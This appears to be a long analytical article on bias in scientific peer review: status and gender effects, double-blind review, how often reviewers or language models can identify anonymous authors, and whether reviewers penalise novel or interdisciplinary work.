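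The last column of this table shows what each odds ratio would mean for a paper that otherwise had a 20 per cent chance of a favourable score:

| Paper has an author who is | Papers | Odds ratio | 95% interval | Chance of a favourable score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 81 | 1.63 | 1.05 to 2.53 | 29% |
| At a top-50 computer science university | 135 | 1.58 | 1.09 to 2.29 | 28% |
| At Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook | 90 | 2.10 | 1.31 to 3.35 | 34% |
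| A woman | 219 | 0.78 | 0.55 to 1.11 | 16% |

The first three results are statistically significant. The result for women isn't, and it fits anything from a substantial penalty to a slight advantage.

At WSDM, the average score was almost the same whether reviewers saw authors' names (−2.07) or not (−1.90), on a scale from −6 to 6. Names affected which papers reviewers liked, but not how generous they were overall. At *Functional Ecology*, showing names raised the average score.

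Reviewers at WSDM could bid for the papers they wanted to review, and those who saw names were slightly more likely to bid for papers from top universities and companies. They may have chosen papers by people whose earlier work they liked, and so been more sympathetic readers from the start. However, they saw the names only in the reviewing system, not on the manuscripts, which may have made the effect smaller than in ordinary single-blind review.

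The experiment also ended before the reviewers' discussion, when everyone could see the names. It therefore shows how names affected scores, but not acceptance.

### How noisy scores can look like bias

Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2019) pointed out in *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review* that two blinded reviewers' scores are a poor measure of a paper's quality. At WSDM the two scores correlated at only 0.38, which on standard assumptions means that about 45 per cent of the variation in their average is noise.

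If famous authors do write better papers and reviewers ignore names completely, adjusting for the blinded scores will still remove only a little over half of the real difference in quality. The rest will look like favouritism, because reviewers who see names are responding to quality that the blinded scores did not capture. By a rough calculation, this could produce the whole estimate for famous authors if their papers scored about two-thirds of a standard deviation higher than others under blind review, a large but not implausible gap.

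Stelmakh and colleagues simulated conferences with no bias and found that the WSDM method could still report bias half the time or more, instead of the intended 5 per cent. Adding papers made this worse, because the larger sample strengthened the apparent evidence for the wrong answer. False alarms could also occur if quality affected scores differently from how the method assumed, or if reviewers had personal habits that affected all their reviews.

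One proposed test for bias doesn't require estimating a paper's quality. It looks at papers on which a reviewer who saw the authors' names and one who didn't disagreed about acceptance. If names don't matter, each reviewer is equally likely to be the one who favoured the paper, whoever wrote it. If the reviewer who saw the names favours the paper more often when its authors are famous, the names are probably helping them. The test uses at most one verdict from each reviewer, so that one person's habits can't count several times.

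This test can't correct for how WSDM assigned papers, including the bidding. Even if reviewers bid without seeing authors' names, software that matches reviewers to papers can create misleading differences between the groups.

Stelmakh and colleagues don't claim that the WSDM findings are wrong. The experiment with Smith and Inoua, where everyone read the same text, suggests that a very famous name can have a large effect. But for less famous authors, the WSDM odds ratios are weaker evidence of the effect's size than their confidence intervals imply. WSDM switched to double-blind review in 2018.

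Noisy scores may also affect a reanalysis of the *Functional Ecology* data. In *Editors Are Biased Too*, Srivastava, Bernardino and colleagues (2024) controlled for reviewers' bias and papers' quality, concluded that editors were biased as well and, like Heesen, argued for hiding names from editors too. But if they measured quality by reviewers' scores, noise in those scores could produce the same finding.

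### Older trials at medical journals

Medical journals ran most of the earlier trials, which together don't show a clear effect on rejection. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (2016) combined three of them, with 564 manuscripts. The odds that a reviewer recommended rejection were 0.77 times as high when the journal hid authors' names, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.39 to 1.50. So hiding names might have cut the odds by more than half or raised them by half. The results differed considerably between trials. A similar analysis of 1,024 manuscripts found no clear effect on the quality of reviews.

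Even a precise average acceptance rate is weak evidence about status bias. Suppose equal numbers of well-known and unknown authors submit papers, and a journal that hides names accepts 30 per cent from each group. If showing names changes these rates to 40 and 20 per cent, the overall rate is still 30 per cent. A trial that compares only overall rates will find no effect, even though showing names has made well-known authors twice as likely as unknown authors to be accepted.

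Bastian reports that the three largest medical trials showed either no effect from hiding names or a small one among reviewers who hadn't guessed the authors. The largest, at the *BMJ*, had 467 manuscripts, including 158 in a comparison group whose members didn't know about the trial. Some of these trials were designed to study the quality of reviews, not bias.

These trials were much smaller than the one at *Functional Ecology*, so they could easily have missed an effect that it detected. Medicine and ecology may also differ in how much reviewers care about names, or in how well journals can hide them, but the trials don't provide enough evidence to tell.

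### Comparisons before and after a change

Some journals and conferences have changed their policy for everyone at once, which makes the effect harder to isolate. SIGMOD, a database conference, began hiding authors' names in 2001. Tomkins and colleagues describe two analyses of senior researchers' acceptance rates after the change. One found no difference, but the other, which applied a more standard statistical test to the same data, did find a difference.

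The journal *Behavioral Ecology* began hiding authors' names from reviewers in 2001 and afterwards published more papers with female first authors. Critics pointed out that comparable journals that hadn't changed their policy saw a similar increase. The increase may have come from more women entering the field rather than from the policy.

### Finding reviewers for anonymous papers

The evidence doesn't suggest that people are less willing to review a paper when they can't identify its authors, a worry that might make editors hesitate to hide names. At *Functional Ecology*, people were more likely to accept an invitation to review when it didn't name the authors, and Fox reports that this shortened the average time to a decision by about 3.5 days. At WSDM, reviewers who couldn't see names bid for 24.9 papers on average, compared with 19.9 for those who could.

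*Peer reviewers' willingness to review, their recommendations and quality of reviews* compared the *Finnish Medical Journal* before and after it switched to double-blind review in 2017. The share of invitations that led to a report was 67 per cent before and 66 per cent afterwards.

A laureate's name attracted reviewers in Huber and colleagues' experiment. But few authors are that famous, and an ordinary name may give a busy reviewer another reason to decline.

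### Why optional blinding works differently

Some journals let authors decide whether to hide their names. Authors who benefit most from being named have the least reason to choose anonymity, so the policy leaves much of their advantage in place.

In McGillivray and De Ranieri's study of the *Nature* journals, 12 per cent of submissions used the double-blind option, excluding papers transferred from another *Nature* journal. The share was 4 per cent for authors at the world's ten top-ranked universities, 8 per cent for those ranked 11 to 100, and 13 per cent for lower-ranked ones. It was 32 per cent in India and 22 per cent in China, but 7 per cent in the United States and 5 per cent in Germany. Men and women chose double-blind review about equally often.

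When anonymity is optional, reviewers can also reasonably take a missing name as a sign that a paper is less likely to come from a famous university. Among the *Nature* papers from ranked universities, the top ten produced 11 per cent of those with names and 4 per cent of the anonymous ones. Reviewers can't make this inference from a missing name when a journal hides everyone's.

Papers whose authors chose anonymity did worse at the *Nature* journals, both when editors screened them and after review, but this doesn't mean that hiding names hurt them. Editors could always see the names, so hiding them can't explain the worse results at screening. Perhaps these authors submitted weaker papers on average, or editors took the request for anonymity as a sign that the authors doubted their work.

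Authors seem even less interested in hiding their names from editors. *Peer review trends in six fisheries science journals* reports that only 30 of 28,970 submissions, or 0.1 per cent, used a triple-blind option. The researchers left these papers out of their analysis because there were so few.

Fox recommends that journals make anonymity compulsory, because authors from richer countries are less likely to choose it. The British Ecological Society announced in *Double-anonymous peer review reduces reviewer bias, finds three-year trial* that it would do this at all its journals, starting with *Functional Ecology*.

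### How often reviewers identify the authors

Removing the names from a manuscript doesn't always make it anonymous. In surveys during the *Functional Ecology* trial, about 60 per cent of reviewers of anonymous papers said they knew or suspected who the authors were, and about 90 per cent of these guesses were at least partly right. At the *BMJ*, 42 per cent of reviewers identified the authors correctly.

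Ecologists often work for years on the same species or at the same site, so other specialists may recognise a study from its subject. Reviewers at *Functional Ecology* also used the methods and references as clues. Authors can also reveal their identity more directly. In one study that McGillivray and De Ranieri cite, 34 per cent of 880 manuscripts at two radiology journals contained information that might or definitely would reveal the authors or their institution.

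When reviewers correctly guess who wrote a paper, the measured effect of blinding is smaller. If 54 per cent of reviewers identify the authors and then behave as though they had been told, a trial will detect only 46 per cent of the effect of complete anonymity, so the full effect would be about twice the measured one. This is only a rough guide, because reviewers probably recognise well-known authors more often, and those may be the authors whose names influence reviews most. The measured effect is more relevant to a journal deciding whether to hide names, since its own reviewers will also guess.

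If a paper has been posted as a preprint, reviewers can also identify its authors by searching for the title. The *Nature* journals told authors who chose double-blind review not to post preprints. In 2016, the machine-learning conference then called NIPS allowed preprints but asked reviewers not to look for them.

Few reviewers at *Functional Ecology* said they had seen a preprint of the paper. Ibrahim and colleagues' comparison of papers with and without identifiable authors suggests that preprints may matter more in machine learning.

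### Language models that identify authors

Computers could identify some authors before modern language models existed. Tomkins and colleagues cite a method that was right 40 to 50 per cent of the time, and 80 per cent for authors with at least 100 earlier publications. It relied on citations, so a journal could have made it less effective by hiding the reference list. Newer models can often identify an author from the text alone.

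Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave several models recent papers about language processing and asked who had written them. The models couldn't search the web and received no list of possible authors. Ninety papers remained after the researchers excluded those that a detector classified as AI-written. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, named at least one author for 46 per cent of these. The papers were newer than its training data, so it couldn't have remembered who wrote them.

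In a smaller test on 34 papers, the researchers examined how much a model could infer about authorship from a paper's topic. They asked Claude Opus 5.5 to name two researchers who worked on the problem. One of the two was an author for 12 per cent of papers when the model was given five keywords, and for 53 per cent when it was given the title and abstract. When it was given the full text and had to name the author, it was right for 76 per cent. With so few papers, these figures could easily be off by 15 percentage points, but they suggest that the abstract often contains much of the information needed to identify an author.

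Authors can't easily prevent this by changing their writing style. When Desai and colleagues had another model paraphrase all 120 papers, Opus 5.5's success rate fell only from 35 to 31 per cent. Citations to the authors' own work made a larger difference. Opus 5.5 identified an author in 61 per cent of papers with such citations and 30 per cent of those without, although only 18 papers had them.

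A reviewer may already have a few possible authors in mind. Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, tested this by giving two models a paper's title and abstract, along with the names of its last author and four other people who worked on similar topics. The better model chose correctly 42 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for random guessing. When the wrong names came from unrelated fields, it was right 69 per cent of the time.

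Twenty graduate researchers who tried the same task chose correctly only 11 per cent of the time, which Gloire and Mitra present as a nearly fourfold advantage for the model. But the researchers did worse than chance. The right name was among their top four choices only 61 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 80 per cent. Something about the task or its scoring may have led them away from the right answer, so comparing the model with chance is more informative than comparing it with the researchers. Both models were much older than those in Desai and colleagues' study, so newer ones might do better.

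The two studies differ on whether famous authors are easier to identify. In Desai and colleagues' tests on several kinds of writing, models rarely named people they had described as unfamiliar and did much better with those they had described as very familiar. This would give the least anonymity to prominent researchers, whose names are most likely to influence a reviewer. Gloire and Mitra found little difference between senior and junior authors, but their models only had to choose a name from a list.

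Models can identify reviewers too. Fable 5.2 identified the writer of 55 per cent of 15,136 reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference that had never published the reviews or the reviewers' names. Reviewers who expect authors to identify them may be less willing to criticise a paper, whether or not the journal hides the authors' names.

Neither study measured how often reviewers ask a model who wrote a paper, or whether the answer changes their verdict. At *Functional Ecology*, hiding names changed the results even though about half the reviewers could identify the authors. If models raised that share to 90 per cent, and reviewers treated a correct guess like a printed name, blinding would have about a fifth of the effect the trial found.

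## Do reviewers mark down novel and interdisciplinary work?

If reviewers distrust unfamiliar ideas, double-blind review won't help the people who propose them, because hiding authors' names doesn't hide how unusual their work is. *Nature* once rejected Enrico Fermi's paper on the weak interaction, a fundamental force of physics, for being "too removed from reality". Raynard Kington, a former director of the NIH, has said the system probably discourages funders from supporting truly transformative research. Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022) mention both examples in *Is novel research worth doing?*, but warn that case studies tend to pick out occasions when peer review failed.

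A bias against novelty would differ from confirmation bias, because a reviewer with no opinion on a question might still be wary of an untried way of answering it.

### How researchers measure novelty

Most large studies define a new idea as an unusual combination of old ones. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, applied this definition to medical research proposals. A librarian gave each proposal an average of about 12 keywords from the standard list used to index medical papers. The researchers then calculated the share of each proposal's possible keyword pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. Twelve keywords make 66 pairs, so a proposal with six new pairs would score about 9 per cent.

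Other researchers use the journals that a paper cites. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016), in *Bias against novelty in science*, looked for pairs of journals that no earlier paper had cited together. Teplitskiy and colleagues used a measure by Brian Uzzi and colleagues, which also counts pairs that are merely rare:

z = (times papers cited both journals − times expected by chance) / standard deviation expected by chance

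The expected numbers come from a simulation that shuffles citations at random but keeps each journal's total the same. A low z means papers rarely combine the two journals. Each paper has many pairs, and so many z-scores. Teplitskiy and colleagues measured a paper's novelty by its unusual pairs (the 10th percentile of its z-scores) and its conventionality by its typical pair (the median). A paper can score high on both if it adds a few unusual combinations to an otherwise ordinary reference list.

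Experts often disagree about how novel a paper is, which makes it hard for researchers to measure novelty by asking them. *Checkability and the Editorial Gate* (2026), a critique of editors' decisions, cites work in which several editors of one journal independently screened the same submissions. Their agreement was modest, and the disagreement came from subjective criteria such as novelty and likely interest. Experts who dislike a new idea may also refuse to call it novel.

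The same paper can count as novel by one of these measures and conventional by another. A study that overturns an accepted result with standard methods may cite only the usual journals, so it will count as conventional by a citation measure. On Boudreau and colleagues' measure, a proposal with a few new elements in a familiar setting differs only in degree from one where nearly everything is unfamiliar. If reviewers like the first kind of proposal and reject the second, researchers who use different measures could easily reach opposite conclusions.

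### Medical research proposals

Boudreau and colleagues ran their study inside a real competition for small grants at an American medical school. The competition drew 150 short proposals for research on endocrine diseases, which affect the body's hormones. The researchers recruited 142 evaluators from the school's faculty and randomly assigned each 15 proposals to score from 1 to 10 for likely impact. Evaluators didn't know who had written the proposals and didn't discuss them with each other.

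After adjusting for topic, the applicant's record and features of the proposal such as its length, the researchers estimated that the most novel proposal would score 2.7 points lower than the least novel. The most novel fifth accounted for most of this penalty. Among the less novel proposals, a little more novelty raised the score.

This is a large penalty on a 10-point scale, but it depends heavily on the adjustments. Without them, the correlation between novelty and scores was only −0.03, or a difference of about 0.3 points between the least and most novel proposals. Boudreau and colleagues defend the larger figure by pointing out that their controls explained almost as much of the variation in scores as a separate term for each proposal did, and that adding further controls made little difference. That makes it less likely that a missing variable explains the penalty. But the estimate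 uses only the 689 scores with full information about the applicant. At about 14 scores per proposal, these come from around 49 proposals, so the most novel fifth may contain only about ten.

Boudreau and colleagues randomly assigned evaluators to proposals but couldn't randomly assign novelty, so their experiment gives stronger evidence about the effect of expertise than about the effect of novelty. Evaluators whose own work was closest to a proposal scored it about 0.9 points lower than those whose work was furthest away. The researchers think specialists notice more problems.

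### What became of rejected papers

Journals' mistakes are easier to study than funders', because authors can publish a rejected paper elsewhere. Siler, Lee and Bero (2014), in *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping*, followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals, including *The BMJ*. The submissions were made in 2003 and 2004, according to Bloom (2014) in *Peer review and gatekeeping*. Papers that editors and reviewers had liked more generally received more citations. But of the 808 papers eventually published, the journals had rejected the 14 most cited, 12 of them without review.

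This is not strong evidence that leading journals avoid exceptional work, because the three journals accepted only 62 of the 1,008 manuscripts. If they had chosen at random, they would have missed all 14 of those papers more than 30 per cent of the time. Of the 1,008 manuscripts, 772 were desk-rejected by at least one journal, so we would expect about 11 of the 14 to be desk-rejected by chance. Editors were therefore not clearly harder on the papers that later succeeded than on others, but they did fail to recognise them, which is disappointing given how well they judged the rest.

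Siler and colleagues also measured citations, not novelty. A paper on a useful laboratory technique may be widely cited without containing a radical idea, and editors may reasonably think it unsuitable for a journal read by doctors.

*The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* gives a more favourable picture of editors and reviewers. Papers published after another journal had rejected them received, on average, 40 per cent as many citations as the median paper in the journal that published them. But a few extraordinary papers would hardly change this average, so it can't show whether journals miss them.

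Wang and colleagues did measure novelty, in 1,056,936 research articles from 2001. Novel papers' citations varied more than other papers' and took longer to arrive, so over a short period novel papers were less likely to be among the most cited. They also tended to appear in journals with lower impact factors than expected. (A journal's impact factor is the average number of citations to its recent papers.)

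Leading journals may have rejected these papers, but Wang and colleagues studied only published work, so they couldn't see where it was first submitted. Some researchers may never have tried a leading journal, like the women in Ni and colleagues' survey who thought their work wasn't novel enough. Researchers with unusual papers might instead hold back because they expect editors to find the work too strange.

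The delay in citations can also cause outcome tests to miss a bias against novel papers. If researchers count citations after only two or three years, novel papers that a journal held to a higher standard may look no better than its other papers.

Novel papers may also take longer to get through review, according to Information Matters' *Higher novelty, longer handling process* (2022), which summarises a study by Liang, Mao and Li. Reviewers could be making more demands of them, or editors could just have trouble finding qualified reviewers.

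### Journals that favoured novel papers

The strongest evidence against a general penalty comes from Teplitskiy and colleagues, who had records of rejected as well as accepted papers. They analysed 20,538 submissions to the biology journals *Cell* and *Cell Reports* and 6,785 to 47 physics journals. On average, the journals accepted 32 per cent of these papers. After adjustment for conventionality and features such as the number of authors, the acceptance rate was 5.9 percentage points higher for the most novel fifth of papers than for the least novel fifth.

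Editors were responsible for most of this advantage. They sent the most novel papers to reviewers 5.6 points more often across all the journals, and 14.5 points more often at *Cell*. Reviewers' recommendations were only weakly related to novelty overall, although reviewers at the physics journals somewhat favoured novel papers. Among papers with similarly favourable reviews, editors accepted the most novel fifth 7 points more often than the least novel, and 18 points more often at *Cell*.

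Conventional papers had an even larger advantage. The most conventional fifth had an acceptance rate 19.9 percentage points higher than the least conventional fifth, though at *Cell* the pattern was reversed. At most of these journals, then, papers that made a few unusual connections within a familiar literature were the most likely to be accepted.

This may partly reconcile the results with those of Boudreau and colleagues. The most novel proposals in their study had the largest share of new keyword pairs, so many probably lacked a familiar core. Teplitskiy and colleagues would have classed similar papers as both novel and unconventional, and unconventional papers did badly at most of the journals.

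However, the advantage for novel papers could be partly an artefact of missing data. Teplitskiy and colleagues calculated novelty from published reference lists, so they could include a rejected paper only if they found it published elsewhere. About half of *Cell*'s rejected submissions are missing, and only 15 per cent of the original 44,350 physics submissions remain.

An invented example shows how this could matter. A journal receives 100 novel papers and 100 ordinary ones, and accepts 20 of each. Sixty of the rejected ordinary papers later appear elsewhere, but only 40 of the rejected novel ones do, because other journals dislike them too or their authors give up:

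| | Novel | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 100 | 100 |
| Accepted | 20 | 20 |
| Rejected, then published elsewhere | 40 | 60 |
| Apparent acceptance rate | 33% | 25% |

The journal has treated the two groups alike, yet novel papers appear to have an 8-point advantage, which is larger than the 5.9 points in the real data. If novel papers are easier to publish elsewhere than ordinary ones, the error goes in the other direction.

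Teplitskiy and colleagues checked their results on *Cell* papers for which they had the original manuscripts, and novelty still predicted acceptance. This suggests that changes to the reference list during review didn't produce the result. But they say they had both the submitted and published versions of these 2,778 papers, so the check still leaves out rejected papers that were never published anywhere.

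The missing papers are a weaker objection to the finding that reviewers were neutral. They would hide a penalty only if they were mainly the novel papers that reviewers liked least. That is possible, but *Cell*'s editors would still have shown a marked preference for novelty among papers with similar reviews.

### Why a good idea may fail as a proposal but succeed as a paper

Teplitskiy and colleagues offer another explanation for why studies of grants and studies of journals conflict, based on a model by Kevin Gross and Carl Bergstrom. An idea can surprise reviewers only if they initially think it is probably wrong. The results in a paper can change their minds, but a grant proposal is written before there are any results.

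Suppose a reviewer thinks a safe project has an 80 per cent chance of working and a novel one has a 10 per cent chance, and values success at 1 for the safe project and 5 for the novel one. The safe proposal has an expected value of 0.8 and the novel one 0.5, so the reviewer funds the safe one. Now suppose both projects go ahead and succeed, and after seeing the results the reviewer is 98 per cent sure of the safe finding and 90 per cent sure of the novel one. The papers are then worth 0.98 and 4.5, so the same reviewer prefers the novel paper.

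This reviewer does not dislike novelty at either stage. Whether funders should accept the first decision depends on how much they value rare successes. If success with the novel project were worth ten times as much, its expected value would be 1.0, and the reviewer should fund it. Funders that want breakthroughs therefore need to tell reviewers how much risk to accept, because a reviewer who aims for a high success rate will reasonably choose safe projects.

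The model fits the evidence, but nobody has tested it by following the same ideas from proposal to paper. The two sets of studies also differ in field, measure and who made the decisions, and any of these could explain their different results.

### Interdisciplinary work

Interdisciplinary research draws on more than one field, but it isn't necessarily novel. A standard study in health economics, for example, combines two fields in a familiar way. Reviewers could like new ideas within their own field and still be wary of work that crosses into another.

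*Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success* (Bromham, Dinnage and Hua, 2016) examines 18,476 proposals to the Australian Research Council's Discovery Programme between 2010 and 2014. It adapts a measure of biodiversity, treating fields of research rather like species. A proposal scores higher when it is split more evenly between fields and when those fields have less in common. An even mix of ecology and law would score higher than an even mix of ecology and zoology, or than an ecology proposal with a small legal component.

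Proposals that were more interdisciplinary won funding less often. According to Nature Asia, this was true regardless of the year, the main field or the number of fields involved. Bromham said in *Despite advantages, cross-discipline research has a lower chance of receiving funding* (2016) that the pattern also held across institutions, and that the next step was to investigate why.

These data can't show that assessors undervalued the interdisciplinary proposals, which may have been weaker, because the researchers had no independent measure of quality. Mastering two fields is hard, and a team that spreads a fixed budget across both may plan a weaker study in each. Applicants may also add a second field that the project doesn't need because a funder says it likes interdisciplinary research.

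Teplitskiy and colleagues found a similar pattern at journals, using a rougher measure. They counted the different journals a paper cited, relative to the length of its reference list. Papers one standard deviation broader than average had an acceptance rate about 4.6 percentage points lower. When they analysed the journals separately, though, only *Cell Reports* showed a clear penalty in overall acceptance. A wide range of cited journals might also mean that a paper was poorly focused or didn't suit the journal.

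### Dislike, misunderstanding or weaker work

Reviewers might mark down novel work because they dislike it, perhaps as a threat to their own ideas. If so, the specialists closest to a topic should be the hardest on novel proposals about it, since they have the most to lose. Boudreau and colleagues found no significant sign of this, but their estimate was imprecise. It was consistent with a novelty penalty anywhere from 2.5 points smaller to 1.7 points larger among the closest evaluators than among the most distant ones. Teplitskiy and colleagues argue that if reviewers were protecting their own ideas, they would give novel papers worse recommendations, which they generally didn't.

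Boudreau and colleagues prefer the explanation that evaluators misjudge novel work. Experts learn to recognise a good study from earlier ones, and this experience may mislead them when a proposal departs too far from what they know. This would explain why only the most novel proposals were marked down, and why evaluators of every kind behaved similarly.

Reviewers may mark down interdisciplinary work because none of them understands the whole project. In *Why are interdisciplinary research proposals less likely to be funded?*, Bammer argues that specialists may be poorly equipped to judge a proposal's plan for combining fields, and that different kinds of interdisciplinary research may need different review processes.

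However, reviewers with less expertise don't always give lower scores. In the medical competition, evaluators who knew less about a topic gave higher scores. But they were all medical researchers, and someone assessing a proposal from a completely unfamiliar discipline might withhold a high score because they can't tell whether the work is sound.

Novel work might also be weaker on average. Boudreau and colleagues acknowledge they can't rule this out. At the journals, novel papers didn't appear to be worse. Teplitskiy and colleagues' estimates imply that a paper at the 90th percentile for novelty received a little over 20 per cent more citations in its first year than one at the 10th percentile. In a smaller set of biology papers they followed for five years, the association between novelty and citations was negative, but it changed with the choice of controls. This pattern is odd if novel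 papers usually gain recognition late, as Wang and colleagues found, and it makes citations an unreliable guide to whether editors were right to favour them.

### When one low score is enough

Novel work could lose out even if reviewers gave it fair scores on average. Suppose that three reviewers score each of two proposals out of 10:

| | Scores | Average | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional proposal | 7, 7, 7 | 7 | 7 |
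| Novel proposal | 10, 7, 4 | 7 | 4 |

A funder that ranks proposals by their average score will treat the conventional and novel proposals as equal. If it rejects any proposal with a score below 5, only the conventional one remains, even though one reviewer thought the novel one was outstanding.

When any reviewer can veto a proposal, adding reviewers makes this worse. If each reviewer has a 10 per cent chance of scoring the conventional proposal below 5 and a 25 per cent chance of scoring the novel one below 5, their chances of surviving three independent reviews are 73 and 42 per cent. With five reviewers, they fall to 59 and 24 per cent. If the funder averages scores instead, extra reviewers reduce the effect of one unusual opinion.

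Disagreement can also help a proposal. Suppose that a funder averages three reviewers' scores and accepts only proposals with an average of at least 8. A proposal that deserves a 7 will be accepted about 4 per cent of the time if individual scores have a standard deviation of 1, and about 19 per cent of the time if the standard deviation is 2. So even if reviewers disagree more about novel work, whether that hurts the work depends on how the funder combines their scores.

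The available evidence doesn't suggest that reviewers disagree more about novel work. Boudreau and colleagues found that scores for the most novel proposals were no more spread out than scores for the rest. Their estimate makes it unlikely that the spread grew by more than about an eighth between the least and most novel proposals. Teplitskiy and colleagues found no extra disagreement about novel papers either, but their measure was cruder, since it treated "accept" and "major revisions" as the same recommendation. Neither study reported whether reviewers disagreed more about interdisciplinary work, where people from different fields might apply different standards.

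Panels may behave differently once members learn what the others think. *Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2021) tested this in two grant competitions by showing evaluators scores from other people that were higher or lower than their own.

### How a funder could tell the explanations apart

A funder could test most of these explanations in one experiment, because it controls who reviews each proposal and which ones receive money. It could begin by randomly assigning some interdisciplinary proposals to reviewers who have worked in all the relevant fields, and the others to specialists in one field. If lack of expertise causes the penalty, the first group of proposals should score higher than the second, relative to conventional proposals read by the same reviewers.

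Funders could use the individual scores already in their archives to work out which proposals would have won under different rules, without any new reviews. If novel proposals lose when one low score is enough to reject a proposal, but not when the funder averages the scores, the rule is at least partly responsible.

To find out whether novel proposals deserve their low scores, the funder would have to support some proposals that reviewers rejected, ideally by choosing at random among those with similar scores. If novel projects then did better than conventional ones with the same score, reviewers had undervalued them. If the two groups did equally well, the novel proposals probably deserved their low scores. The funder would need to wait long enough for novel work to gain recognition, and to count major successes as well as average results, because a few breakthroughs might justify many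 failures.

Reviewers could also give separate estimates of each project's chance of success and its value if it succeeded. If they consistently underestimated novel projects' chance of success, that would point to misunderstanding. If their estimates were accurate but they still gave low overall scores to projects with a high expected value, they would be showing a dislike of risk or novelty.

Such an experiment would have to be large. If 5 per cent of conventional projects and 10 per cent of novel ones led to a major success, the funder would need more than 400 of each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

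## Are women and minority researchers judged more harshly for equal work?

Reviewers who see an author's first name can usually tell whether the author is a woman. The best-known evidence that this affects their verdicts comes from Sweden. Women who applied for the Swedish Medical Research Council's postdoctoral fellowships in the 1990s succeeded less than half as often as men. *Nepotism and sexism in peer-review* (Wennerås and Wold, 1997) investigated whether the women had weaker records. The council refused to give Wennerås and Wold the reviewers' scores, but a court ruled in 1995 that the scores were official documents, which anyone in Sweden may read.

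### Swedish medical fellowships

Five reviewers scored each of the 114 applicants in 1995 from 0 to 4 on scientific competence, the relevance of the proposal and the quality of its methods. The council multiplied each reviewer's three scores and averaged the five results. Women scored 10 per cent lower than men for competence, 7 per cent lower for methods and 5 per cent lower for relevance. Because the scores were multiplied, women's final scores were 19 per cent lower (13.8 against 17.0). Sixteen of the 62 men won a fellowship, compared with four of the 52 women.

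To compare people with similar records, Wennerås and Wold measured applicants' output in six ways. The measure that best predicted competence scores was "total impact", the sum of the impact factors of the journals in which someone had published. A paper in a journal with an impact factor of 3 counted for 3 points, and a paper in *Nature* for 25. The average applicant had 40 points. Apart from a small bonus for a letter of recommendation, their equation was:

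competence = 2.09 + 0.0033 × total impact + 0.21 (if a man) + 0.22 (if tied to a committee member)

A woman therefore needed 64 more impact points than a man (0.21 / 0.0033) to receive the same score, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 35 to 93. That is about three extra papers in *Nature* or *Science*. Adding 64 points would take an average applicant from 40 to 104, or 2.6 times as much output (the article's text gives 2.5).

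A tie to a committee member was worth 67 points, even though the council didn't let that member score the applicant. Only about 14 applicants had such a tie, and the confidence interval was 29 to 105 points. A woman with no ties needed 131 more points than a man with a tie, and only three of the 114 applicants had that many points in total.

The figure of 64 points is so large partly because reviewers gave publications little weight, with 100 extra impact points raising an applicant's competence score by only a third of a point. Total impact is also a crude measure of an applicant's record, since it credits the fifth author of a paper as much as the first. If reviewers were responding to a better measure, the equation would understate how much a good record helped, and so overstate how many extra papers a woman needed.

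A crude measure can also make real differences between applicants look like bias, as Stelmakh and colleagues argued about the WSDM conference, but that probably can't explain the whole gap here. Women's competence scores were 0.25 points lower than men's before adjusting for measured differences and still 0.21 points lower afterwards. By a rough calculation, a perfect measure of output would remove the gap only if total impact captured no more than a sixth of the real variation in applicants' records.

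The study covers only one year at one funder. Ward and Donnelly (1998) could not confirm its findings for Australian research fellowships, and Bornmann and Daniel (2007) could not confirm them for postdoctoral fellowships from the Boehringer Ingelheim Fonds, a German foundation.

*Positive bias for European men in peer reviewed applications for faculty position* (Holst and Hägg, 2017) updated the investigation at the Karolinska Institutet, a medical university in Sweden. It found a bias favouring European men, so an applicant's origin may have mattered as well as their sex. But reviewers may judge faculty applications differently from fellowship applications, so the study doesn't directly test whether the 1995 result would recur.

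### Averages across many funders

In *Gender differences in grant peer review* (2007), Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel combined 21 studies and found that men's odds of winning a grant were about 7 per cent higher than women's. If 20 per cent of women succeeded, about 21 per cent of men would.

Marsh, Bornmann and colleagues (2009) re-examined this evidence, which covered 353,725 proposals in eight countries. Of 66 sets of results, 40 showed no statistically significant effect of gender, and the lack of a general effect held across countries, years and disciplines. The other 26 were significant, whereas chance alone would produce only about three. Gender gaps therefore probably exist in some programmes, even if they largely disappear when all programmes are averaged.

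*Gender differences in peer reviews of grant applications* (Marsh, Jayasinghe and Bond, 2011) examined individual reviews instead of funding decisions. Its analysis of 10,023 reviews of 2,331 proposals from the sciences, social sciences and humanities supported the hypothesis that a researcher's gender makes no difference.

Women could also be at a disadvantage in ways that success rates don't measure. Athena's Angels' *Gender differences in grant applications and their impact on scientific productivity*, a summary of a 2023 meta-analysis by Schmaling and Gallo, reports that women receive smaller grants than men and succeed less often when they reapply. Some studies have found that women ask for less money, so reviewers aren't necessarily responsible for the smaller grants.

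### Judging the scientist or the science

Grant reviewers usually assess both the applicant and the plan. A change in Canadian funding allowed Witteman, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Female grant applicants are equally successful when peer reviewers assess the science*, to see which of the two mattered more for women. In 2014, the Canadian Institutes of Health Research began replacing its traditional grants with two new programmes:

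| | Project programme | Foundation programme, first stage |
|---|---|---|
| Share of score for the research | 75% (ideas and methods) | 25% (a one-page summary) |
| Share of score for the applicant | 25% (expertise, experience and resources) | 75% (leadership, productivity and contributions) |
| Men's advantage in success rate | 0.9 points | 4.0 points |

The advantages in the last row cover each whole programme and are adjusted for age and field of research. Men's advantage in the traditional programmes was also 0.9 points, and only the Foundation gap was significantly larger. The Foundation gap arose mostly at the first stage, before applicants submitted a full proposal. An advantage of four points is large relative to the overall success rate of 15.8 per cent.

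Witteman and colleagues analysed 23,918 applications from 7,093 people, but they tested each of the two new programmes only against the traditional ones. The evidence that the new programmes differ from each other is therefore weaker than it looks. A rough calculation from the paper's confidence intervals puts the direct comparison close to the usual threshold for statistical significance.

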